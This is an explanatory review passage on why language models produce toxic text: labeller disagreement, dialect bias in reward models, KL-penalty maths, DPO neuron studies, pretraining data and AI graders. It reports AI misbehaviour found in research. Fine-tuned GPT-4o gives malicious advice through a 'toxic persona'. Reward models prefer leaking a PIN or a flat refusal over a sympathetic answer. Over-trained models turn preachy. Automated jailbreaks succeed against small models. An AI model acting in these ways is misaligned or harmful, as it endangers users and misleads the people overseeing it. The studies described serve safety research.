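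Six people, three of them members of the group a post was about, rated how toxic the post would be to that group on a scale from 1 to 5. A score above 3 counted as toxic. By that measure, members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 per cent of posts.

Outsiders didn't simply overlook harm. For most groups, they were more likely to see harm that members didn't see:

| Group the post was about | Typical disagreement |
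|---|---|
| Black people, LGBTQ+ people, women, Jewish people | Outsiders saw more harm than members |
| Asian people | Outsiders saw less harm than members |
| Latino people, Mexicans, Muslims | Both kinds about equally common |

Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans have become especially alert to offence against some groups and therefore overestimate it. The wording of the question may add to this, because outsiders had to guess how someone else would feel. A cautious labeller who isn't sure whether a joke would hurt gay people might choose "toxic" to be safe.

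In ModelCitizens, labellers who were not women, mostly men, rated posts about women as more toxic than women did. Ali and colleagues found the opposite for answers about gender, which men rated as less toxic than women did. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) also describes earlier research in which women were more likely than men to label posts about gender as sexist. The studies used different questions and texts, which may be enough to explain the reversal. Because the results conflict, "men are more lenient" is too simple a rule for choosing labellers.

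Some of the 27.5 per cent is ordinary disagreement unrelated to membership. If 70 per cent of people would call a post toxic, two panels of three people drawn at random from the same population would reach different majority verdicts about a third of the time. Panels would differ far less often on clearer posts, but agreement within the eight groups was only 0.30 to 0.47, so many posts can't have been clear. The stronger evidence that membership matters is that outsiders saw more harm for some groups and less for others, which chance can't easily explain.

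When labelers also saw the comments before and after a post, disagreement fell for posts about Black and Asian people and rose for posts about the other six groups. On average, outsiders missed more harm once they had seen the discussion. Labels on isolated sentences may therefore poorly predict what people would object to in a long conversation with a chatbot.

Suvarna and colleagues also trained toxicity detectors on the different labels, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested them on 669 posts and counted an answer as correct if it matched the members' verdict:

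| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 64.3% |
| Outsiders' labels | 72.3% |
| Majority vote of members and outsiders | 74.9% |
| Members' labels | 75.2% |

Members' labels performed best, as expected when members also supply the correct answers. They beat the majority vote by about two posts and outsiders' labels by about 19, while training on outsiders' labels gained more than 50 posts over no training. As in Ali and colleagues' study, most of the benefit came from having relevant human labels at all.

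Perspective agreed with members only 58.6 per cent of the time. About 60 per cent of the posts in the dataset aren't toxic, so a program that labelled every post non-toxic would have done about as well. Studies that use Perspective to measure abuse aimed at minorities may therefore reflect those minorities' views poorly, even when their overall toxicity scores look sensible.

### Labellers who disagree with themselves

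In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether the labels reflect opinions that people really hold. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Somebody who has never thought about whether a sarcastic answer is harmful will still choose a label when asked.

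They looked for such cases in two public datasets. In the first, PRISM, people rated chatbots' answers and sometimes saw the same exchange more than once. One person gave a chatbot's routine greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The second case is easier to understand, because a neutral answer can seem balanced or evasive depending on the rater's mood.

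The second dataset, PluriHarms, is more relevant to harm labels. A hundred people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers picked out seven pairs of similar prompts. When the same person had rated both prompts in a pair, the scores were at least 15 points apart in 36 per cent of cases. That figure overstates the inconsistency, because in four of the pairs the prompts differed enough in meaning that one should have scored higher. For the three pairs that meant the same thing, scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. In the most extreme case, a labeller gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

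Ghafouri and colleagues found that such errors leaned in one direction, whereas random errors would mostly cancel out in a large dataset. The more consistent half of the labellers rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent labellers, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

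This shows how much can depend on what sounds like routine data cleaning, but not that the new verdicts were better. A person who scores nearly every dangerous prompt between 95 and 100 can't be 15 points inconsistent, while a person who scores around the middle has room to vary. Part of the link between consistency and strictness may therefore come from the scale. Removing inconsistent labellers would then also remove people with a higher tolerance for harm, whose views may be sincere.

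Ghafouri and colleagues do not establish whether such filtering would produce better reward models. The labellers rated single prompts, not pairs of answers, and it may be easier to choose the ruder of two answers consistently than to score one prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some comparisons between clearly better and worse answers probably reflect stable preferences.

The researchers report that inconsistency remained even among people who passed attention checks, which counts against inattention as the explanation. Demographic, political and psychological characteristics also explained almost none of it, so a developer couldn't remove it by hiring different kinds of people. A simple precaution is to show labellers a few items twice and compare their answers.

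This complicates Ali and colleagues' advice to preserve disagreement. When two people disagree, they may hold different values, or one of them may have clicked almost at random. Researchers can't distinguish these cases using a dataset with one label per person per answer.

### Dialect mistaken for abuse

Labellers can also mistake an unfamiliar way of speaking for rudeness. The best-studied case is African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap et al. (2019) found that features of this dialect were associated with toxicity labels in several widely used datasets. Detectors trained on these datasets learned the association and were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English or by self-identified African Americans.

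That same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a similar bias in detectors trained on five Twitter datasets, according to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). The result has held up well enough that the main disagreement is about its cause.

Prejudice is one possible explanation. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), labellers who scored higher on a measure of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist. But the correlation was only 0.089, so these beliefs accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Unfamiliarity with the dialect may matter more. According to *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, people who don't speak it are over-represented on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where many researchers have hired labellers.

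Sap et al. also tested a simple remedy, which was to tell labellers that a tweet was probably in African American English. Labellers who were told this were significantly less likely to call the tweet offensive, so part of the problem lay in how people read the tweets. But *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that such a hint can encourage labellers' prejudices instead of correcting them.

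All of this concerns detectors, but reward models might have the same bias. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. It used a set of rules to turn the prompts and answers into African American English, then checked how often each model still scored the better answer higher.

All 17 reward models did worse on the text translated into African American English. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When a user asked for a partner's phone PIN in mainstream American English, one model correctly scored a refusal higher, but when the exchange was in African American English, it scored an answer that gave a PIN higher. In another example, a different model scored a flat refusal above a sympathetic answer to a question about where to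 have a sick dog put down.

Mire and colleagues also compared how reward models scored the same answer in African American English and in mainstream English. Every model scored the African American English version lower, often by a wide margin. The models also scored answers in mainstream English higher when the user had written in African American English. A chat model trained with such a reward model would learn to avoid the dialect.

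The evidence from text written by people is much weaker. For 2,365 pairs of texts, mostly tweets in African American English paired with mainstream English versions, six reward models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the African American English version higher, and two showed no clear difference. Speakers of the dialect had rated the naturalness of one part of the automatic translation at 3 out of 5, so the reward models may have given the translated text lower scores because it was clumsy. But the test on human text was also flawed, because it included no prompts and reward models are built to score answers to prompts. It remains uncertain whether reward models give lower scores because of the dialect itself.

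The tests covered general quality and safety rather than toxicity specifically, so a low score could mean "badly written" as easily as "offensive". Mire and colleagues think the drop in accuracy comes partly from a shortage of African American English in preference data. Such a shortage could lower accuracy even if labellers never marked the dialect down.

Bias of this kind makes a model more likely to treat harmless speech as a problem, much as GPT-2 refused more harmless questions about some ethnic groups after training on the HH dataset. It doesn't directly make a chat model abusive, but it could let harmful answers through, as in the PIN example, if the reward model is less reliable when a user writes in the dialect.

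Training reward models to score African American English more favourably won't necessarily please its speakers. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot that used it less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Understanding a user's dialect and imitating it are different goals, so labellers would need a separate question for each.

### Whose judgement should count

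Researchers who agree that labels reflect particular people draw different conclusions. In *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) argue for giving more weight to the people a text is about. Members of a targeted group often know more about what is hurtful and have more to lose if a harmful text gets through. They are usually a minority of the labellers, so a majority vote can easily override their opinion.

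Their toxicity detector predicts what each group of labellers would say about a text and then combines the predictions:

P(toxic) = Σ π(a, t) × P(toxic according to group a)

Here t is the group the text is about, and π(a, t) is the weight given to labellers from group a when judging texts about t. The weights for each t add up to 1. Suppose the detector predicts a 30 per cent chance that a Black labeller would call a post about Black people toxic, and a 60 per cent chance for labellers from each of three other groups. The post passes with a score of 0.3 if Black labellers get all the weight, but is flagged with a score of 0.525 if all four groups count equally.

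The detector had an F1 score of 0.65, compared with 0.55 and 0.49 for two earlier designs. F1 combines the share of toxic posts the detector caught with the share of its warnings that were right. Keeping several labels from the same group helped slightly more than reducing them to one. But Gupta and colleagues gave all the weight to the targeted group in every test, so the results don't show that this weighting is better than an equal one. The score also fell to 0.59 when the system had to infer which group a post was about.

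That last difficulty would be worse in a chat model, because some outputs target no group, such as an insult to a user's cooking, and others target at least two, such as a joke about Muslim women. Members of a group also disagree among themselves. This approach could make models less strict. In ModelCitizens, following the judgments of Black people, women and LGBTQ+ people would usually have meant flagging fewer posts.

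Ali and colleagues prefer to keep the whole range of opinion in the training data. This avoids deciding in advance whose view is right, and their results suggest that it can also reduce toxicity. But ordinary RLHF later removes much of the disagreement. If 60 per cent of labellers prefer one answer and 40 per cent prefer another, a reward model that fits these labels perfectly gives the two answers scores that differ by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If training then reaches the best possible balance between reward and a KL penalty with weight β, it multiplies the ratio of the answers' probabilities by e^(gap/β), which is about 58 when β is 0.1. Two answers that were equally likely before training would then have probabilities of about 98 and 2 per cent.

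A developer who wants to preserve the minority's preference therefore has to do more than keep the minority's labels. The developer could let users choose the tone they want, or train different versions for different groups. But a user who enjoys cruelty towards other people could then request a model that produces it.

The remaining option is to set one standard by policy and have labellers apply it. Gupta and colleagues' formula allows this too, with weights that follow a platform's guidelines or legal requirements. A fixed standard is easier to publish and check. It also guides labellers who have no settled opinion, which should reduce the kind of inconsistency Ghafouri and colleagues found. Ali and colleagues object that fixed principles can impose a narrow set of values, because someone, usually the developer, has to write them.

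Using AI models to label text doesn't settle whose standard applies, but Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, found that labels from three such models didn't consistently agree more with one demographic group than with others.

A chat model that serves the general public probably has to follow some common standard, because it must either write a given joke or decline. But the people who write the standard can still learn from the labels if the dataset records who gave each one. If Asian labellers regularly object to answers that the rules allow, or Black labellers see nothing wrong with posts that the rules forbid, the developer has a specific reason to change the rules, which a single majority verdict would have hidden.

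## Why the ability to produce toxic text survives training

A model learns to write abuse from its pretraining text, before labellers compare its answers. Hiring different labellers might change which insults become rare, but the model would still have learned all of them.

### Abuse in the pretraining data

Gehman and colleagues measured how much toxic text went into GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They scored its training data, about 8 million web documents, with Perspective. An estimated 4.3 per cent, or about 340,000 documents, scored 0.5 or higher. OpenAI had already excluded pages linked from a list of offensive Reddit forums, but at least 4,000 of the remaining documents had also been linked on a white-nationalist forum that Reddit banned.

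GPT-2 had a 48 per cent chance of producing toxic text at least once in 25 attempts at continuing a harmless sentence opening. Some of the riskiest harmless openings ended with a quotation mark or with the start of a common insult, such as "full of".

Gehman and colleagues then tried several remedies, including further training on non-toxic web pages. The table gives the chance of at least one toxic output in 25 tries:

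| Version of GPT-2 | No opening | Harmless opening | Toxic opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| Further training on toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |
| Original, with a list of banned words | 27% | 43% | 81% |

Retraining on clean text reduced toxicity a great deal when the model wrote without an opening, and less when it continued a toxic one. Part of that difference comes from the measure, which falls slowly when the starting rate is high. If every opening were equally risky, the chance of toxicity on a single try would have fallen by about three-quarters with no opening and by more than half with a toxic one. Still, the retrained model wrote something toxic for most toxic openings. Banning a list of swear words and slurs made little difference, so the problem extended well beyond those words.

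Gehman and colleagues ask whether a model can ever fully forget toxic text through further training. Their results come from GPT-2, which is very small by current standards and was not trained on human preferences, so they don't establish whether a chat model can. RLHF also differs from further training on clean text because it penalises bad answers as well as rewarding good ones.

### What the KL penalty leaves behind

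RLHF makes low-scoring answers less likely, and the balance between the reward and the KL penalty determines by how much.

Imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another. The model gains some of the second answer's reward and loses some of the first's. The penalty changes too, because it grows as an answer becomes more likely than it was at the start. Once the model has reached the best possible balance, no such move can help, so reward minus penalty must be the same for every answer to a given prompt. Solving for the new probability gives:

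π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) builds its method, DPO, on this formula. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies the same formula to training that rewards verifiably correct answers, so it isn't limited to human feedback.

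Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one toxic and one polite, and reward/β is 2 lower for the toxic one. Training multiplies the toxic answer's odds by e⁻², or about 0.135. If its starting probability is 10 per cent, its odds fall from 0.11 to 0.015, a probability of about 1.5 per cent. But suppose the context, such as a thread full of insults or an instruction to play a bully, raises the starting probability to 90 per cent. The odds then fall from 9 to 1.22, and the toxic answer still has a probability of about 55 per cent.

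This example assumes the same reward gap in both contexts, which may be wrong. If a user asks the model to act like a bully, a reward model that favours obedience might score the insult above the polite reply. If reward/β were 2 higher for the toxic answer, training would raise its probability from 90 to about 98.5 per cent. Something similar may have happened to InstructGPT, which was more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be offensive. A constant reward gap against toxic answers can't explain that result, because it would have made the model less toxic under every instruction.

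How much training suppresses a toxic answer also depends on the size of the reward gap. With β at 0.1, a gap of 2 in reward/β is a gap of only 0.2 in reward, which is what the reward model would learn if 55 per cent of labellers preferred the polite answer. If 95 per cent preferred it, the reward gap would be 2.94, and training that reached the best balance would divide the toxic answer's odds by about 6 trillion. Hardly any context could offset that. Under the formula, the probability of a toxic answer never reaches zero, but it can be negligible. If a trained model is often abusive in some context, the reward gap was probably small or reversed there, or training stopped well short of the best balance.

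In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) give a further reason for keeping the penalty. Without it, the ideal model would produce only the highest-scoring text, over and over. They contrast the penalty with a hard rule, such as never using a curse word. Such a rule gives any text containing a curse word zero probability and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. The simplest way to enforce it is to filter out any text that breaks it, which leaves the model itself unchanged.

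Prompts may still bring out a behaviour that training has made rare. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, 2023) proves within a theoretical framework that, for any behaviour that still has a nonzero probability, there is a prompt that can trigger it.

Experiments confirm that a strong penalty can hold back safety training. *Safety Instincts* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model for answering with confidence. With β, which sets the strength of the penalty, at 0.01, the trained model's defence rate was 93.6 per cent. Halving β raised the rate to 98.3 per cent, cutting failures by almost three-quarters.

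Some researchers now leave the penalty out when they train models to reason. *Learning When to Think* (2026) omits it because it discourages a model from finding new strategies. The 10 and 90 per cent example doesn't describe such training. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, as β approaches zero, the ideal model gives only the highest-scoring answers among those the starting model could already produce. That would eliminate toxic answers if the reward reliably gave them lower scores, but a reward for solving maths problems depends little on whether an answer contains insults.

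### Toxic directions inside GPT-2

The formula describes how likely different answers are, but not what happens inside the network. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens inside GPT-2 medium, a version with 355 million parameters.

For each token, GPT-2 medium keeps a list of 1,024 numbers, which its 24 layers update in turn. Each layer has 4,096 neurons of the kind Lee and colleagues studied. Each neuron responds to certain patterns in the list and adds its own pattern to it. Researchers call these patterns directions, because the list can be treated as a point in space and adding a pattern moves the point.

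Lee and colleagues first trained a probe, a simple classifier whose only input is these internal numbers, on about 560,000 comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic. The probe learned a direction that separated the two kinds with 94 per cent accuracy. The researchers then picked out the 128 neurons whose directions were most similar to the probe's. Some of these neurons made swear words more likely, and others did the same for words such as "idiots" or "arrogant".

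To test whether these directions produced toxic text, the researchers subtracted them while GPT-2 continued 1,199 especially provocative openings from RealToxicityPrompts. Subtracting the probe's direction lowered the average Perspective score from 0.453 to 0.245, and subtracting a single neuron's direction lowered it to 0.305.

Next, Lee and colleagues used DPO to train GPT-2 on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 generated the preferred continuation without steering and the rejected one while the probe steered it towards toxicity, and no labeller compared the two. The team prepared 24,576 pairs, but the model stopped improving after about 6,000. Its toxicity score on the provocative openings was then 0.208, less than half the original.

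DPO barely changed the toxic neurons. Lee and colleagues compared the weights before and after DPO using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. It was above 0.99 throughout the network, including for the toxic neurons. However, these neurons were less active after DPO because tiny changes in many earlier neurons had added up and moved the model's internal numbers away from the patterns that activate the toxic neurons.

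Similar weights alone are weak evidence that an ability has survived, since a short round of training seldom changes weights much. The researchers' last experiment provides stronger evidence. In the detoxified model, they multiplied by ten the weights that determine how strongly seven of the toxic neurons respond. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO, and the model's general language ability hardly changed.

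Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty, which DPO inherits from RLHF, keeps the changes small and spread out, but they did not test this by training a model without the penalty.

### Why a few neurons are not enough

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) later corrected part of this account. Andrew Lee, the first author of the GPT-2 paper, also co-wrote this one. It covers GPT-2 medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, all trained on the same kind of machine-made pairs.

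Yang and colleagues reasoned that if DPO worked mainly by reducing the activity of toxic neurons, then reducing only their activity should have nearly the same effect. To test this, they set the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their average activity after DPO, changing nothing else. They then did the same with a much larger set of neurons. The table's toxicity scores come from Detoxify, so they aren't comparable with the Perspective scores above.

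| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons changed | Larger set changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |

The 256 toxic neurons accounted for 24 per cent of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5 per cent in Mistral and about 3 per cent in Llama and Gemma. The original explanation was therefore incomplete even for GPT-2, the model it was based on.

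According to Yang and colleagues, DPO makes small adjustments to the activity of neurons throughout the network. Neurons that push towards toxicity become less active, and neurons that push away from it become more active. The researchers divide each kind by whether the neurons' activity was positive or negative before training, which gives four groups. Changing all four groups together reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did.

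The four groups contain only neurons that pushed less towards toxicity after DPO, and these make up more than half of all the neurons. The rest pushed slightly more towards toxicity, so leaving them out may explain why the larger set outperformed DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral.

A separate experiment is harder to dismiss because it used no information from a DPO-trained model. Yang and colleagues adjusted the activity of 55 per cent of the neurons by 1 per cent each, in the direction expected to reduce toxicity. This lowered Llama's toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241, the same score DPO achieved, but the model's text also became somewhat less accurate on a general language test.

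Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO only thinly masks the harmful abilities a model learned in pretraining, and that small changes anywhere in the network might therefore bring them back. This is plausible, but their experiments mostly made models less toxic. It was another study, on GPT-2, that directly showed a small change can restore toxicity. Neither study used labellers' preferences or a separate reward model, and the largest model tested had 8 billion parameters.

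### The "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

OpenAI found something similar in GPT-4o, a much larger model and one of those behind ChatGPT at the time (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). Other researchers had discovered that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment.

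Wang and colleagues produced the same effect with 6,000 examples of bad advice on a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money.

To see what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable kind of text. They trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity as GPT-4o processed pretraining data, which produced 2.1 million features. They then selected the 1,000 features that had become most active after fine-tuning on bad advice and turned each one up in the original GPT-4o.

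One feature, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, had a particularly strong effect. In web text, it responds most to toxic speech by morally dubious characters, and in chat logs, it responds to jailbreaks that tell the model to take on a persona. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and turning it down in the fine-tuned models made misaligned answers less common.

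GPT-4o had already been through OpenAI's safety training when the researchers amplified this feature, so the training had evidently not removed the villainous persona, even if the model rarely behaved that way. Safety training also gave little protection against fine-tuning on bad advice, since a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became misaligned to a similar degree. Safety training helped more when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, for wrong answers.

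Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, including nasty ones. A model can learn to give bad advice by becoming more like a character who would give it, and it then picks up the character's other habits too. Some versions of o3-mini mentioned such characters in their written reasoning, including a "bad boy persona". This might also help explain why telling ChatGPT to speak as a bad person affected its toxicity so much.

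The misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Afterwards, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 per cent misaligned. On a wider range of tests, some bad behaviour had not returned to its original level after 180 steps.

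The quick recovery suggests that the bad examples had strengthened an existing character and the good examples had weakened it again. The character may still be there, as it was after OpenAI's original safety training.

These experiments scored answers for misalignment, not for toxicity such as insults. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts, even if it was polite. A rude but well-meaning answer would not count. The feature's name comes from the texts that activate it rather than from these scores.

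The results give developers a reason to check the answers they train on, since preference datasets often contain harmful answers marked as preferred. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health answers were wrong, or once three-quarters of the code examples were bad. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when 5 per cent of the examples were bad, before any misaligned answers appeared in the tests.

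### Tracing the villains to web pages

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice again strengthened features linked to jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation. It weakened features linked to refusals and to the model's role as an assistant.

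In Gemma 3 27B, the largest of the four, turning up one jailbreak-persona feature made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning on bad advice. Only about a fifth of the features the researchers selected could cause misalignment. Features chosen at random almost never did, so disturbing the network is not enough to explain the effect.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that activated the harmful features most strongly. They found descriptions of villains on fan sites, stories of domination and submission, and blog posts full of mockery. Many of these texts weren't harmful in themselves. A filter that removed only abusive language would probably keep many of them, and a model could still learn from them how a cruel person talks.

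This search can't prove that such pages created the features. The developers haven't published the models' training data, so Vetter and colleagues used a public collection that is probably similar. To test a causal link, they would have had to pretrain models with the pages added or removed, which they couldn't afford.

Vetter and colleagues instead fine-tuned the models on the documents they had found. This produced few misaligned answers and often left the models incoherent, even after an AI model had tidied the text and turned it into questions and answers. New questions and answers that an AI model wrote on the same themes were better at producing misalignment, which reached about 10 per cent in the two Gemma models. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character from pretraining to the assistant's role. The AI-written examples may make that connection more easily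 than web pages do because they resemble an assistant's answers.

### Whether to remove toxic text before training

If a model learns abuse from its pretraining data, the obvious remedy is to clean the data. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) proposes rewriting toxic passages while keeping the rest of their meaning. This method lowered the toxicity probability of GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, from 0.42 to 0.18. The paper argues that later training can't completely suppress toxicity, while cleaning the data deals with its source.

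Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue for leaving some toxic text in the training data. They trained models with the design of Olmo-1B, a small open model with about a billion parameters. Every model received the same amount of filtered web text. They added enough text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to make up between 0 and 25 per cent of each model's data.

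As expected, adding 4chan text generally made the untreated models more toxic. But it also made them easier to detoxify. The table gives average Perspective scores on RealToxicityPrompts, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.0 | 25.8 |
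| DPO | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it generates text, much as Lee and colleagues did with GPT-2. Every treatment worked better on the model trained partly on 4chan text. The benefit was greatest when 4chan text made up roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the training data, and toxicity began to rise again above that share.

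Li, Chen and colleagues think that a model represents toxicity more distinctly if it has seen many examples. A network has to fit many concepts into a limited space, so a rare concept may overlap with unrelated ones. If toxicity overlaps with other concepts, pushing the model away from it disrupts them too. In a very small artificial network, a rare pattern overlapped less with others as the researchers added examples of it. In the Olmo models, adding 4chan text made probes for toxicity more accurate, though only by about one percentage point on average.

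The most striking result comes from DPO, but Li, Chen and colleagues used a general preference dataset that did not focus on toxicity, and it barely improved the model trained without 4chan text. Pairs designed to reduce toxicity, like those used on GPT-2, might have helped that model much more and narrowed its gap with the model trained on 4chan text.

Strong steering also impaired general language prediction in both models, more so in the one trained on 4chan text. Adding that text did not by itself protect a model against jailbreaks. Without steering, an automated jailbreak method succeeded on 82 per cent of harmful requests against the 4chan-trained model and 80 per cent against the other. With strong steering, the rates fell to 38.5 and 46 per cent. The gap between those two rates could be due to chance, since the test used only 200 requests.

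Research on a different kind of unwanted content supports filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed it from pretraining data token by token. Filtering worked better on larger models. For the largest, the effect was equivalent to making training on medical text 7,000 times less efficient. Developers could still teach the filtered models how to respond to medical subjects, which is evidence against the idea that a model needs extensive exposure to a subject before they can control what it says about it.

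Toxic text may be harder to filter out of training data than medical text because insults use ordinary words. A model trained without abusive text may also be worse at recognising abuse when a user needs help with a threatening message. Gehman and colleagues warn that filtering with Perspective could remove a disproportionate amount of text by African American authors because of dialect bias in toxicity detectors.

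The evidence for adding toxic text comes from models with a billion parameters, trained on about 20 to 26 billion tokens. Li, Chen and colleagues advise developers to find the right proportion by experiment and don't recommend a figure as high as 25 per cent. Their best result also depends on successful detoxification after training. Without that step, the model trained on 10 per cent 4chan text would be more toxic than one trained without any.

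## Written rules and AI graders in place of labellers' judgement

Since 2022, the large AI companies have handed much of the work of judging harm to language models that apply written rules. InstructGPT's labellers read OpenAI's instructions and used their judgement to rank answers, but the rankings didn't record their reasons. If OpenAI changed its mind about what counted as harmful, it had to pay people to rank the answers again. With an AI grader, a developer can rewrite a rule and regrade every answer without hiring anybody.

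### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* introduced the approach. The researchers started with a model that had been trained only on helpfulness labels and readily complied with harmful requests. They also had a list of 16 short principles, which they called a constitution, and about 183,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People had written about 42,000 of the prompts, and a language model had written the rest.

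In the first stage, the model answers a prompt and then receives an instruction to criticise its answer, based on a randomly chosen principle. One such instruction is to identify anything harmful, racist, sexist, toxic or illegal. The model then rewrites the answer to remove the faults. It repeats this cycle four times for each prompt, and the researchers use the rewritten answers for supervised fine-tuning.

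In the second stage, the fine-tuned model generates two answers to each prompt. A grader, also a language model, receives both answers with one of the principles and answers a multiple-choice question about which is less harmful. The researchers use the probability the grader assigns to each option as the label.

Suppose the grader prefers the milder of two insults with 80 per cent probability. A reward model that fits this label perfectly will score the milder insult ln 4 (about 1.39) higher than the other, just as it would if 80 of 100 labellers preferred it. A single AI judgement can therefore record a degree of preference that would otherwise require many labellers. But the 80 per cent expresses the grader's uncertainty, which may have little to do with how many people would disagree. When the researchers let the grader reason in writing before choosing, it became almost certain of nearly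 every choice, so they limited its probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent.

People still supplied the helpfulness labels. The reward model learned from both kinds, and reinforcement learning then went ahead as in ordinary RLHF.

Labellers who talked to both models found the constitutional model less harmful than the one trained on human harm labels, and about as helpful. It was also less evasive, because it usually explained why it objected to a request. The test favoured this behaviour, since the researchers had told labellers to prefer a thoughtful objection to an evasive reply if both were harmless.

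Too much training made some models overly harsh towards users who sent harmful prompts and led others to add stock reassurances to most of their replies. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage a preachy or obnoxious tone. A rule against helping with harm can make a model ruder unless the rules also cover how it should refuse.

The grader still only compares answers, so when both are insulting, it picks the milder one. The first stage should make such pairs less common, because it trains the model on answers rewritten to remove abuse.

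### Rule-based rewards

OpenAI's researchers tried grading individual features of an answer instead of asking which of two answers is less harmful. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) explain that labellers had filled gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions. When a user mentioned self-harm, for example, some labellers preferred answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help users in other countries. Correcting this kind of mistake could mean collecting the labels again.

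Their method starts with prompts and a written policy on how to respond to each type of request. The model should comply with some requests, refuse others briefly, and refuse others with sympathy. The researchers break the policy down into statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as "it contains an apology" or "it is judgemental towards the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is then:

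R(x, y) = r(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

Here r is the score from an ordinary reward model trained for helpfulness, each φ is the probability that a given statement about answer y to prompt x is true, and each w is that statement's weight.

Unlike a single preference pair, this can separate a refusal from any rudeness in it. Suppose the policy calls for refusing the earlier request for help breaking into a neighbour's car, with 2 points for refusing and a 1.5-point deduction for insulting the user. A polite refusal then scores 2 points, and a refusal that calls the user a worthless thief scores 0.5.

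The researchers set the weights automatically. They have a language model write good and bad answers, rank these answers using the policy, and adjust the weights until the better answer's total reward exceeds the worse one's by a set margin. They still use some human labels, about 500 hand-labelled answers, to refine the grader's instructions.

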